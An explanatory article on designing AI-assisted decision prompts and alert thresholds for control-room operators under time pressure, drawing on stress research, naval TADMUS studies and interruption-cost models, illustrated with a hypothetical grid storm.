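# Designing AI decision interfaces for operators under time pressure

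## Operators, overload and two kinds of screen

A decision interface is the part of a control system that presents a choice to a person and receives their answer. It matters most where one person supervises automation that produces information faster than anyone can read it, as in a grid control room or a cockpit. That person, the operator, watches the system as it runs and has the authority to act on it or overrule it. A finding is anything the AI system has detected or inferred, whether or not it calls for a decision. Designers can show the operator every finding or ask only for the few decisions that cannot wait.

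In a hypothetical case, one operator is supervising a regional electricity grid at night during a winter storm. An AI monitor reads the line sensors, breaker positions and weather feeds, and produces 400 findings an hour, or about one every nine seconds. Between 21:14 and 21:15 it produces seven. A coastal line has tripped and returned to service. The voltage has dipped at one substation and returned to normal at another. A communications link is down, a door sensor shows an open door, and the forecast gusts have risen slightly. The seventh finding is "Line 7, loading 112%".

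A dashboard shows the state of the system and its findings and leaves the operator to work out what needs a decision. On a dashboard, these seven join a scrolling list beside a map of the grid. Line 6, which runs parallel to line 7, tripped at 21:11 and has stayed out, but that entry scrolled off the screen two minutes ago. The operator has to remember it, recall that line 7 can carry the extra load for only fifteen minutes before it disconnects itself, and subtract the four minutes it takes to reroute the power.

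The alternative is a decision prompt, a message that states one decision, the time left to make it and the options, with or without a recommendation. At 21:15 it reads: "Line 6 is out and line 7 is overloaded. Line 7 will disconnect at 21:26. Decide by 21:22: reroute through Marsh substation, disconnect 8,000 customers, or wait for line 6." The prompt leaves out the other six findings. The decision window for rerouting, meaning the period when that action would still work, runs from 21:11 to 21:22.

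The load in this case is heavy but plausible. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) analyses six months of conventional alarms at one switching desk of FirstEnergy, an American utility. On the worst day the desk received 6,467, or roughly 270 an hour. The industry guideline cited in the paper treats 300 a day as the most an operator can manage, a limit the invented operator passes in 45 minutes. The FirstEnergy desk was in "flood", meaning ten or more alarms in ten minutes, 26.3% of the time. Almost half of its alarms only reported that something had returned to normal. One lesson the utility drew was "We are asking Operators to decide which alarms to ignore".

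Storms add many events of that kind. When a fault trips a line, automatic equipment often restores it within seconds, and the trip may need no action from anyone. National Grid's *5 ways we keep electricity network protected storms* reports that around 45 circuits tripped during Storm Arwen in November 2021 and that automatic reclosing started at once. Other trips need a great deal of action but look much like these on a scrolling list. *Strategic operational management of GB national energy transmission system during extreme events* (2026) describes Storm Éowyn, in which simultaneous line faults across northern Britain cut off around a hundred thousand homes and the control room had to intervene.

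### Selecting what matters and choosing the action

A dashboard differs from a prompt in who selects what matters, which is a separate question from who chooses the action. The second question distinguishes status displays, which show the current situation and leave the choice of action to the operator, from command displays, which give an instruction without the reasons. Designers can combine the answers to these two questions in any way, as the storm case shows.

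| | The operator chooses the action | The system names the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator selects what matters** | All seven findings appear with their values | All seven appear, some with an instruction beside them, such as "reroute line 7" |
| **The system selects what matters** | Only the overload appears, with a deadline and three options | Only the overload appears, with the same deadline and options, and "reroute" marked as the one to take |

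People tend to overlook the lower left cell, where the screen prompts the operator for a decision without recommending one. A recommendation shown with its reasons falls somewhere between a status display and a command display, and experimenters have studied that range in its own right.

The distinction between selecting a problem and recommending an option matters because the errors have different consequences. If the monitor recommends the wrong option, the operator is still looking at the right problem and can see the other options, but if it selects the wrong problem, the right one never appears. A designer who only wants to save the operator's attention needs the monitor to select problems, but not to recommend options.

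Choosing what to show operators does not require AI. Bhatt and colleagues recommend that control rooms split their alarm stream into alarms that need action within about thirty minutes, status information that the operator only needs to be aware of, and equipment data that can go straight to maintenance staff. Engineers write these rules in advance, so operators can learn what the rules leave out. It is harder to learn what an AI monitor leaves out if it judges each finding as it arrives.

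### What pressure does to attention and memory

Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, a report for system designers, lists time pressure as an acute stressor, along with noise, threat, ambiguity and high workload. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA, define stress more narrowly as the anxiety people feel when they face a threat and doubt that they can manage it. A hard task that someone feels able to handle may even improve performance. They also write that cockpit designers seem to assume people in an emergency will think as well as they do when sitting safely on the ground, a criticism that applies to control rooms too.

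The effect researchers report most often is a narrowed search. In one experiment in the NASA review, participants tracked a target in the centre of their view and watched for lights at the edges. Loud noise improved their tracking but worsened their detection of the lights. Novice divers on a simulated dive in a pressure chamber also missed more of the outer lights, while their performance on the central task stayed steady. An operator absorbed in one overloaded line might similarly miss an entry at the edge of a dashboard.

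Other results in the review conflict with this. In some experiments stressed people ignored irrelevant material better than usual, and in others it distracted them more. Dismukes and colleagues make the weaker claim that people under stress have less control over their attention. They may lock onto one task or jump to whatever stands out most. Most of the laboratory tasks were simple and few participants were experts, so the reviewers call it speculative to apply the results to real flight operations. If the weaker claim is right, a conspicuous message will capture a stressed operator's attention whether or not it is important, which helps if the system has chosen the right message to highlight and does harm if it hasn't.

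Working memory, the small store of information a person holds ready for immediate use, suffers more consistently. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, found that acute stress impaired both working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules. In a commentary, Dang (2017) disputes how the meta-analysis sorted the tests of inhibition, a different function. The operator needs working memory throughout the sum that the dashboard requires at 21:14 (line 6 out, fifteen minutes' grace, four minutes to switch).

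The evidence that stress also makes people forget pending tasks is much less clear than designers tend to assume. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment. McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025), in *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, describe a Los Angeles controller who forgot to clear one aircraft for take-off before clearing another to land; 34 people died in the collision. The NASA review is inconsistent on whether stress causes such failures. Its overview states that laboratory stress impairs prospective memory, but its appendix reports that nobody had published a study of the question.

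McGuire and Gutzwiller ran an experiment in which 101 participants, most of them serving military officers, steered a real robot from room to room and sorted identity badges in each. Participants also had to remember to press a special key whenever a doctor's badge came up and to state the room number before moving on. The researchers put half of them under stress with difficult timed problems, followed by constant white noise. Stress made no difference to how well participants remembered the key press, but the stressed group remembered 74% of the room numbers, against 46% for the unstressed group. Participants rated the stress as moderate, and the sample fell short of the planned 152, so the result is weak evidence about real emergencies. The earlier experiments they summarise also had mixed results.

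Participants in the same experiment sorted badges more slowly while they had a pending task to remember, even when they didn't forget it. In the calmest group, the average response time rose from 721 to 846 milliseconds. A prompt with a visible deadline leaves operators with less to keep in mind, however stress affects memory.

Finally, people under stress rely on their first plausible reading of a situation. Klein reports that they may stick to it despite contrary evidence, and Dismukes and colleagues find that they decide more hurriedly and consider fewer alternatives. The usual example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members announced that the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Several behavioural scientists blamed the crew's expectation of an attack.

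Klein thinks the display is more likely to blame. It showed altitude as a four-digit number among other numbers on a side screen, without any trend, so a crew member had to watch it for perhaps five to ten seconds to tell a climb from a descent. The crew may have confused altitude with range, or called up the figures for another aircraft. Klein doubts that more time would have changed the outcome, because everything the crew believed they knew fitted a hostile fighter. He also warns against blaming stress too readily, because in many studies it did not reduce the quality of decisions, and sometimes improved it. The Navy responded to the incident with TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress.

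Accident records suggest that operators need more help understanding a situation than choosing what to do about it. Dismukes and colleagues identified 212 crew errors in twelve airline accidents. Fifty were failures to understand or assess the situation, by far the largest group, and only sixteen were poor decisions or poor choices of action. The analysis cannot separate the effects of stress from those of workload or surprise, and the reviewers suspect that investigators use "poor decision-making" as a catch-all. Still, the counts suggest that a menu of options will not be enough, because it makes choosing easier but doesn't correct a misread situation.

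### Knowing too little, trusting too much

Those crews lacked situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the storm, the operator has it if she knows that line 7 is carrying 112% of its rating, that the loss of line 6 caused the overload, and that line 7 will disconnect at 21:26. A dashboard can show her the first of these without the other two.

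Four further terms describe how an operator responds to the machine, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has been reliable for some time. Suppose the monitor wrongly marks one line trip in a hundred as "restored". After a quiet autumn, the operator no longer opens any of the files marked "restored". She is complacent even on a night when every file is right, because the term describes how much she checks.

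*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, despite other available evidence to the contrary. For example, a repair crew phones to report that line 6 is lying across a road, but the operator goes by the screen, which shows the line as restored. Or a wall gauge shows a transformer getting steadily hotter, but she does nothing because no prompt has appeared.

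*Overreliance* is accepting AI advice when it is wrong. For example, the monitor recommends rerouting through Marsh substation, where a breaker is out for maintenance, and the operator agrees. This is overreliance even if she had no way of discovering the mistake, though it would then be unfair to call it bias. Complacency makes overreliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because unchecked advice may still be right.

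*Alert fatigue* is the opposite problem, in which people respond less, or more slowly, to alerts after many that needed no action. If thirty prompts in a row concern lines that restored themselves, the operator may leave the thirty-first for three minutes, even though it could be the one about line 7. The same operator can have both problems in a single shift, answering prompts slowly and not wondering what the monitor has left out.

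### The price of selection

Reading everything is hardly a solution. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. They had twenty minutes, or just under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The storm operator has only nine seconds per finding, with people's power supply at stake.

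So someone or something has to select. A prompt spares the operator the searching and remembering that pressure makes unreliable, but she comes to depend on whoever or whatever does the selecting. Faas and colleagues cite an account by Sterz and others in which an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A good prompt helps with the means and, by preventing exhaustion, may help with self-control, but it can also take away the knowledge. The test for either kind of screen is therefore oversight quality, meaning how reliably the operator stops the AI's wrong actions in time without blocking the right ones.

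When a selector shows a needless prompt, it wastes a few seconds, but the operator can see that the prompt was needless. If it omits a necessary prompt, nothing on the screen reveals the error. Suppose the monitor misreads line 6 as restored and treats the overload on line 7 as a passing fluctuation. The dashboard still shows "Line 7, loading 112%" at 21:14 as one of seven entries, so the operator could notice it if she looked. With prompts alone, she learns of the overload when the line disconnects at 21:26.

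## Listing the operator's decisions and their deadlines

To build a decision prompt rather than a dashboard of sensor data, the designer has to start from the operator and list the decisions she may have to make and the deadline for each. A monitor can pick out the findings that matter only if someone has already worked out which decisions they might affect.

Human-factors researchers call this work cognitive task analysis, meaning the study of what experienced people notice, judge and decide in their jobs. In a control room it would go roughly like this:

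1. Interview experienced operators about real incidents that they handled. Ask about one particular night, not about what they usually do, and put the events on a timeline.
2. Go back along the timeline and mark every point where the operator could have acted differently. Each of these is a decision, even if she chose to wait.
3. For each decision, record the cues she used, the options she had, who had the authority to choose, the decision window, and the cost of doing nothing.
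4. Combine the decisions that recur, and show the list to other operators, who will remember other incidents.
5. Take each type of finding that the monitor can produce and link it to the decisions for which it is a cue. Mark the types that feed no decision.

Whether a finding needs a prompt depends largely on what happens if everyone ignores it. If nothing bad happens, the finding may still be interesting, but the operator doesn't need a prompt about it.

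The list may well be longer than the designer expects. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports an analysis by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller of 14 real incidents from the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where officers direct the ship's air defence. The incidents contained 183 decisions, or about 13 each. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was happening, such as whether an aircraft was a threat. The other 80 were decisions about what to do, and the officers intended only 20 of them to end the incident. With the remaining 60, they were seeking more information, managing resources or putting the ship in a better position. A designer who listed only the dramatic choices in the storm, such as cutting off customers, would miss smaller decisions that also have deadlines, such as sending a crew to look at line 6.

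### What naval officers failed to do

TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress), the Navy programme that followed the *Vincennes* disaster, is an example of this method. According to Hutchins and colleagues, a second disaster also prompted the programme. The commander of another warship, the *Stark*, judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and 27 of the crew died. On the *Vincennes*, the crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide whether to shoot, and five people at separate displays all mistook an airliner's climb for a descent. A general instruction to shoot sooner would have made the *Stark* disaster less likely but the *Vincennes* disaster more likely, and an instruction to shoot later would have had the opposite effect.

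Before designing a new display, the researchers measured how officers performed with simulated versions of the existing ones. Six pairs took part in this baseline experiment, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, the two people who decide how the ship responds. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest in each and many others in the background. The researchers counted an error only if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14 errors, with a range from nine to 22, though the researchers do not specify whether that covers one scenario or a pair's whole session. On average the officers carried out half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. (These are the orders that lay down when a ship may warn, threaten or fire.)

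Most of the errors were omissions, such as taking no defensive action against aircraft within firing range or never issuing a warning that the rules required. Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of these omissions to overloaded attention and working memory, a plausible explanation that the experiment did not test. Interviews would probably not have revealed the omissions, because an officer can't describe a decision he never noticed he had to make. Designers therefore need to watch operators in a simulator as well as interview them.

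Reminders would not have prevented all the errors. Of those the researchers attributed to lost situation awareness, 55% were wrong actions and 45% were omissions. The most common wrong actions were incorrect warnings, most of which went to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace or were at the wrong level of severity. A reminder to warn an aircraft could have caused more of these errors if it came too early. The list of decisions therefore needs to include the earliest time for each action as well as the latest.

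### Bars and a moving pointer

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes each of the six display modules in the prototype that came out of this work. "Track" is the Navy's word for an aircraft or ship that the sensors are following. The right-hand column below adds an invented counterpart from the storm.

| Module | What it showed | Counterpart for line 7 |
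|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, course, altitude and range, and whether the system rated the track a threat | Current loading and voltage |
| Track history | The track's path over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Loading over the past half hour, against the line's rating |
| Response manager | Planned actions, and when each would work | Reroute or disconnect customers, each with its deadline |
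| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the threat rating, and the assumptions behind it | Evidence for and against line 6 being out |
| Comparison to normal values | How well each measurement fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Whether the loading fits an ordinary winter peak |
| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks, with the next action for each | The most urgent lines and transformers |

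The response manager is the module closest to a decision prompt. When an officer selected an aircraft, the module drew a scale of its distance from the ship. Each action in the ship's standing orders had a bar on that scale, running from the earliest point at which the action would be effective to the latest. A pointer showed the aircraft's current distance, so any bar level with the pointer marked an action the officer could usefully take now. Colours separated the actions he had taken from those still to come. The track history used the same scale and pointer, so he could look across from an action to the aircraft's behaviour that called for it.

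Because the bars measured distance, the deadline in minutes depended on the aircraft's speed. Suppose an aircraft is 40 miles away and closing at 8 miles a minute, and the officer must start jamming its radar before it comes within 24 miles. He has two minutes. If the aircraft speeds up to 10 miles a minute, he has 96 seconds, although the bar has not moved. A countdown fixed at the moment of the alert would have given him 24 seconds too many. Similarly, for control room operators, a transformer trips at a certain temperature, so the time left depends on how fast it is heating, and the monitor has to keep recalculating that time.

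The module named the action and showed why it was time to take it, combining a command display with a status display. Its designers wanted to avoid a "checklist mentality". Officers who tried the prototype asked to adjust the actions and timings themselves.

Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, expected the system to filter out aircraft that were unlikely to matter. By 1996 the designers had dropped the filter, because officers who tried early versions wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire. This is a good reason to mark findings that feed no decision rather than delete them.

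*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) tested the prototype with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its current displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order between teams. At set times, they asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then.

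Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time. Failures to take such action had prompted the design. These teams spoke less often to exchange sensor data. They did not warn more aircraft or aim fire-control radar at more of them, though several expert judges thought holding back could be the right choice in a peacekeeping mission. All the significant results passed the usual 5% test, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

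The experiment does not show how much of this the response manager achieved, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately. They were also evaluating their own design. Officers were looking at the prototype in 66% of the observers' one-minute samples, mostly at the upper half, which held the response manager and two other modules. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes the programme's final experiment, which does not settle the question either, because it compared eight teams that had both the prototype and special training with eight that had neither. The case for showing deadlines as bars is that they are well matched to the errors officers made and that the whole package did well when tested.

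### Recognition and the list of options

TADMUS based its view of the decision-maker on Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making, which describes how experienced people decide when they have little time. They recognize that a situation resembles others they have met, and this brings to mind a sensible goal, the cues to watch, what should happen next and an action that worked before. In the simplest case they act at once. If they are less sure, they imagine carrying out the action and look for problems. If they find one, they adjust the action or consider the next most typical one. They consider options one at a time and stop at the first that seems workable.

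The study of 14 naval incidents fits this model. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the officers made 95% of their 80 action decisions by recognition, and generated and compared several options in only 5%, or about four decisions. Morrison and colleagues give 94% and 6% for the same study. They describe recognition here as finding the applicable tactic in the rules of engagement. This makes the result less surprising, because officers with prepared responses have little need to compare alternatives. The share of decisions made by recognition could be lower in a job with fewer rules.

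If the model is right, a prompt that opens with three options of equal weight makes an expert do work she would normally skip. She needs the cues first. "Line 6 is out and line 7 is overloaded" may be enough for her to think of rerouting, and she can then use the options to check that she has missed nothing. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein et al., 1993), Marvin Cohen similarly argues that decision aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer.

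*The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare* (St. John, 1998) tested whether the list of options affects what officers order, using 16 naval officers, half of them highly experienced. They looked at printed snapshots of air-defence situations for up to 15 seconds each and gave an order. Every officer saw the same eight snapshots with three versions of the response manager. The first listed all the standard responses. The second listed only five mild, defensive responses for aircraft that were probably commercial, and only the remaining responses for probable enemies. The third listed all the responses but used colour to pick out those that suited the aircraft. St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and that they could order something else or do nothing.

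The officers tended to order what was on their list. For the commercial aircraft, their orders differed significantly between versions, and the experienced officers were as susceptible as the others. The list changed their orders but not their ratings of how threatening each aircraft was. St. John concludes that the list works as a memory aid, directing attention to some responses and away from others. The effect did not appear for enemy aircraft, although he had found it for both kinds in an earlier experiment. The officers also worked from a printed snapshot, which is very different from a live emergency.

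Even an expert is therefore unlikely to choose an option that the prompt leaves out. Suppose the storm operator could ask a neighbouring region to take some of line 7's load. She may not think of it if the prompt offers only rerouting, disconnecting customers and waiting. Officers who used the colour-coded version gave orders much like those they gave with the full list, which suggests a remedy. A prompt can put the likely options first, keep the others visible, and always include waiting and its consequences.

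### Calculating the deadlines in the storm

At 21:40 the monitor reports three new problems. Transformer 3 is overheating and will trip, or disconnect itself, in six minutes. A line over a road is sagging under its extra load and will hang too low in 50 minutes. A meter reads zero on a line that is plainly carrying power.

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

time left to decide = time until the harm − time the action takes

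Switching the transformer's load to another transformer takes two minutes, so the operator must decide within four minutes. Moving load off the sagging line takes ten minutes, so she has 40 minutes to decide on that. The meter is faulty and needs a technician at some point, but she has no decision to make about it.

| | Transformer 3 | Sagging line | Faulty meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cues** | Oil temperature and how fast it is rising | Line temperature and height above the road | Zero reading on a live line |
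| **Options** | Switch the load, disconnect customers, or let it trip | Move load, have the road closed, or wait | None tonight |
| **Authority** | Operator | Operator for the load, police for the road | Maintenance |
| **If nobody acts** | 5,000 homes lose power at 21:46 | The line becomes dangerous at 22:30 | Nothing changes |
| **Decide by** | 21:44 | 22:20 | No deadline |

The operator has at most four minutes to decide about the transformer. If the monitor's forecast could be a minute out, leaving only five minutes, and switching sometimes takes three, the safe figure is two minutes. She also needs time to read the prompt and think. If simulator sessions show that this takes a minute, the prompt must appear by 21:41 to be useful in the worst case. Without these allowances, the deadline will look exact, but operators will sometimes miss it through no fault of their own.

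Each option also has its own deadline. Disconnecting customers takes perhaps 30 seconds, so the operator can still do it at 21:45, when it is too late to switch the load. The top of the prompt should show the deadline for the first option she would regret losing. Once that deadline passes, the prompt should show the remaining options instead of disappearing.

The decision about the sagging line can wait, and a prompt about it at 21:40 would distract the operator from the transformer for no benefit. (Ranking decisions with overlapping windows is part of setting the threshold for interruptions.) The monitor still has to update the deadline, because another fault could increase the load on the line and cut the time left from 40 minutes to ten.

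A meter fault can also matter to the operator. If the monitor uses the meter's reading to estimate the load on transformer 3, the fault makes the six-minute forecast less reliable, and the operator should know. A rule that sends every meter fault to maintenance would miss this connection, so the designer should trace each finding through the cues it supplies.

### Gaps in the list

A list drawn from past incidents covers only what has happened before. Hutchins and colleagues accept that designers cannot anticipate every contingency, which is one reason they regard the expert's judgement as indispensable. Many surprises will be new combinations of familiar events. The loss of the communications link at 21:14 did not affect any decision by itself. But suppose the link carried the command that operates the breaker at Marsh substation. Someone would then have to drive there to reroute line 7,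 which might take 25 minutes instead of four, and the prompt's deadline of 21:22 would be meaningless.

The monitor therefore needs a separate label for findings it cannot match to anything on the list. "Feeds no decision" should mean that someone has considered this type of finding and ruled it out. If the monitor also applies that label to unmatched findings, it will hide the situations nobody has prepared for.

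Sometimes the rules don't permit an action until it is too late to take it safely. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* gives an example from the Persian Gulf, where the rules of engagement told officers to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. The waters were so narrow that a hostile aircraft could often fire on the ship before leaving that airspace, so officers who waited until they were permitted to give a warning could be too late. No display can solve this, but the designer can find such conflicts by comparing the earliest permitted time for each decision with the latest safe time, and raise them with the people who write the rules while there is still time to change them.

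Other decisions have a deadline but nobody responsible for making them. In pilot sessions with ten teams, Hutchins and Kowalski tallied 148 errors. The largest group was 33 cases of losing the tactical picture, followed by 21 messages within the team that nobody acted on. In another 11 cases, the team failed to inform a higher authority. The tally does not separate messages that were nobody's job from those whose recipient was busy, so it is only indirect evidence that responsibility was unassigned. But the researchers also had trouble scoring some reports because there was no clear rule for when a commanding officer had to inform his superior. An officer is unlikely to know when a report is due if observers with a full transcript cannot tell.

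In the storm, the operator may think that disconnecting 8,000 customers is the shift manager's decision, while the manager assumes that she will do it if necessary, and each waits for the other until 21:26. To prevent this, the list should name one role responsible for each decision and a deputy in case that person does not answer. If someone else has to give permission, the time needed to get it counts as part of the action. If the operator had needed the manager's consent to switch the load from transformer 3, and the call had taken three minutes, she would have had one minute to pick up the phone instead of four.

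## Setting the threshold for interrupting the operator

A monitor that has a list of decisions and deadlines can set aside findings that are irrelevant to all of them. The remaining findings still compete for one person's attention, and many will turn out to be false, so the designer needs a rule for when a finding justifies interrupting the operator.

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. Suppose a finding has probability p of being real, and an interruption costs c whether the finding is real or not. If the monitor interrupts, the expected loss is c plus p times the damage the problem does when the operator learns of it now. If the monitor waits, the expected loss is p times the damage when she learns of it later. Interrupting is the cheaper choice when:

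p × (loss if she learns later − loss if she learns now) > c

The part in brackets is the extra loss from waiting, and the whole left-hand side is the finding's score. Here are three findings from the storm, with an interruption cost of 5 on a common scale of harm:

| Finding | Probability it is real | Extra loss from waiting | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** a transformer feeding a hospital may be failing | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Interrupt |
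| **B:** a rural line is about to trip | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Interrupt |
| **C:** a backup meter has lost its signal | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 | Wait |

A comes first, although it is the least certain of the three findings, and C can be reported later. A monitor that ranked findings by confidence would reverse this order, and one that alerted only above 80% confidence would report the meter but not the hospital's transformer.

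The lowest probability at which an interruption is worthwhile is the loss from interrupting divided by the extra loss. This threshold is 5% for A and 50% for B. For C it is 250%, so even certainty would not justify a prompt. Errors in the monitor's probabilities matter when they change which side of the threshold a case falls on. A would still warrant a prompt if its true probability were 10%, but B would no longer warrant one if its true probability were 40%.

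Someone has to decide how much an outage at a hospital, an outage in a village and two minutes of the operator's attention matter relative to one another. The utility's managers should decide this before the storm, because otherwise whoever writes the software will decide it for them.

### Email and the space shuttle

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a Microsoft Research paper first presented in 1999, develops this rule for office software. The system sends an alert if its expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting the user. To calculate that harm, the system estimates the probability that she is in each possible state of attention, using her calendar, her typing and the sound in her office, and weights the harm of disturbing her in each state by its probability. The benefit of the alert is the loss that would otherwise build up before she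 next checked her inbox.

The time until the operator's next unprompted check matters in a control room too. If a fault loses 2 points a minute, waiting for her to notice it herself loses 4 points if she would look in two minutes and 20 if she would look in ten. An operator who stops scanning the dashboard because she expects a prompt therefore increases the loss from every missed prompt.

For email, Horvitz and colleagues assume that loss builds up at a constant rate. On a grid, loss tends to jump when a decision window closes. Rerouting line 7 works as well at 21:21 as at 21:16, but is no longer possible at 21:23. If the operator will be free at 21:18, the monitor can wait until then with little loss, but if she will be busy until 21:25, it has to interrupt. The researchers' more general formula covers this case because it compares the best action available now with the best one available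 later. At 21:23 the operator could still disconnect 8,000 customers, so the extra loss from waiting is the difference between the loss from disconnecting them and the loss from rerouting. That difference is much smaller than the damage from losing the line unprepared.

They also consider combining several messages into one alert. Three findings that score 1.9 each would not justify separate interruptions if the threshold for each is 5, but together they score 5.7, which would justify one combined interruption with a threshold of 5.5. They warn that adding scores overstates the value of related messages. Related messages will be common during a storm, since one fallen tree can produce a dozen findings.

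The researchers tested the estimate of urgency. They trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails, then one of them scored 200 messages by hand, and his scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the software's. This is encouraging, but it comes from one person's judgement of his own email. The paper reports no experiment on whether people worked better when the rule controlled their alerts.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013; first presented in 1995) describes Vista, an earlier system that applied similar reasoning to emergencies. Vista helped flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control monitor the space shuttle's engines. An engineer who saw a fault during an engine burn had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, stop it or redirect fuel, and continuing could destroy the shuttle. Early versions of Vista ranked faults by the expected loss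 from delay in reviewing them.

Horvitz and Barry also devised a way to calculate the value of a piece of information. The software works out the best action with and without the information, then compares the expected results of the two actions, using all the data available to it, including the new information. If both actions are the same, the information has no value for that decision. To get the net value, the software subtracts the harm caused by the time spent reading. In the storm, a finding that the gusts have risen slightly doesn't justify interrupting the operator if she would reroute line 7 anyway, even if the finding is certain and alarming.

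If the model behind the calculation is incomplete, it may rate a finding as irrelevant when an experienced engineer would recognize it as critical. The researchers listed this as an unsolved problem, and they let operators call up all the data manually. NASA put the second version of Vista into service in 1993. The paper reports that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but it does not compare their decisions with and without the system.

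### Two deadlines at once

A score shows which findings deserve a prompt, but it is a poor way to order them when their decision windows overlap. Suppose findings A and B each take the operator two minutes, and she must finish A within five minutes and B within three. If she starts with A because it scores higher, she finishes B after four minutes, a minute late. She can finish both in time by starting with B.

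When there is time for every decision, the monitor should present the finding with the earliest deadline first. When there isn't, and the decisions take about equally long, it should drop the finding with the lowest score. Starting with B leaves only one minute to spare for A, which risks a loss of 30. Starting with A makes it certain that B will be missed, for an expected loss of 9. The operator should therefore deal with A first if there is more than a 30% chance that B will overrun by over a minute.

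### Eight critical findings in 400

So far each finding has had its own probability. Many monitors instead apply a single cut-off, set by the designer, to every finding. Suppose that 8 of the 400 findings an hour are critical. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of those 8 that trigger an alert, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other 392 that also do. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for critical findings.

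| Per hour | Sensitive setting (90% sensitivity, 5% false positives) | Strict setting (80% sensitivity, 1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical findings caught** | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| **False alerts** | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| **Total alerts** | 26.8 | 10.3 |
| **Positive predictive value** | 27% | 62% |
| **Operator's time at 2 minutes each** | 53.6 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| **Critical findings missed** | 0.8 | 1.6 |

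Most of the alerts are false because the 5% false-positive rate applies to 392 findings, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 8. A stricter monitor saves the operator 33 minutes an hour but misses 0.8 more critical findings an hour, so over a ten-hour night it misses 16 instead of 8.

The sensitive setting produces 16.5 more alerts than the strict one and catches 0.8 more critical findings, or about one for every 21 extra alerts. Under the interruption rule, if each alert causes a loss of 5, the extra alerts are worthwhile only if missing a critical finding causes a loss of more than about 103. A failing transformer with an extra loss of 100 would not quite justify them, but a fault that could black out a city easily would.

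That calculation favors the sensitive setting too much because it assumes that the twentieth alert in an hour burdens the operator no more than the first. Suppose alerts arrive at random and she takes them in turn, spending exactly two minutes on each. By standard queueing theory, an alert then waits more than eight minutes on average before she starts on it under the sensitive setting, and about half a minute under the strict one. The prompt about line 7 leaves her seven minutes to decide, so under the sensitive setting she could miss the deadline even if the monitor catches the overload. Storm alerts come in bursts, which makes the waits longer.

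The strict setting is better for an operator who is running the grid alone. A desk with a second person who only checks alerts could use the sensitive setting, since that person can filter out the false alerts and pass on the real ones. Customers whose fault the strict setting would miss have reason to prefer the sensitive setting, but only if someone gets to the alert in time.

Positive predictive value also changes with the weather, even if the monitor stays the same. On a calm night, perhaps one finding in 400 is critical, so only 4% of alerts would be real at the sensitive setting and 17% at the strict setting. An operator who works mostly on calm nights may learn to expect false alerts and still expect them during a storm.

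### False alarms, misses and behaviour

The table is based on an operator who treats every alert alike, but people adjust to the errors a system makes. Researchers follow Joachim Meyer in calling it *compliance* when the operator responds to an alarm and *reliance* when she gets on with other work because the alarm is silent. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, so she answers late or not at all. After frequent misses, she relies on the system less and keeps checking the raw data herself. Alert fatigue is a loss of compliance, and complacency is excessive reliance.

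Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared false alarms with misses. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, which stood in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were real conflicts. The pilots had help from an imperfect alert. In each block of 80 aircraft, it made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for 12 of the pilots, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses for another 12.

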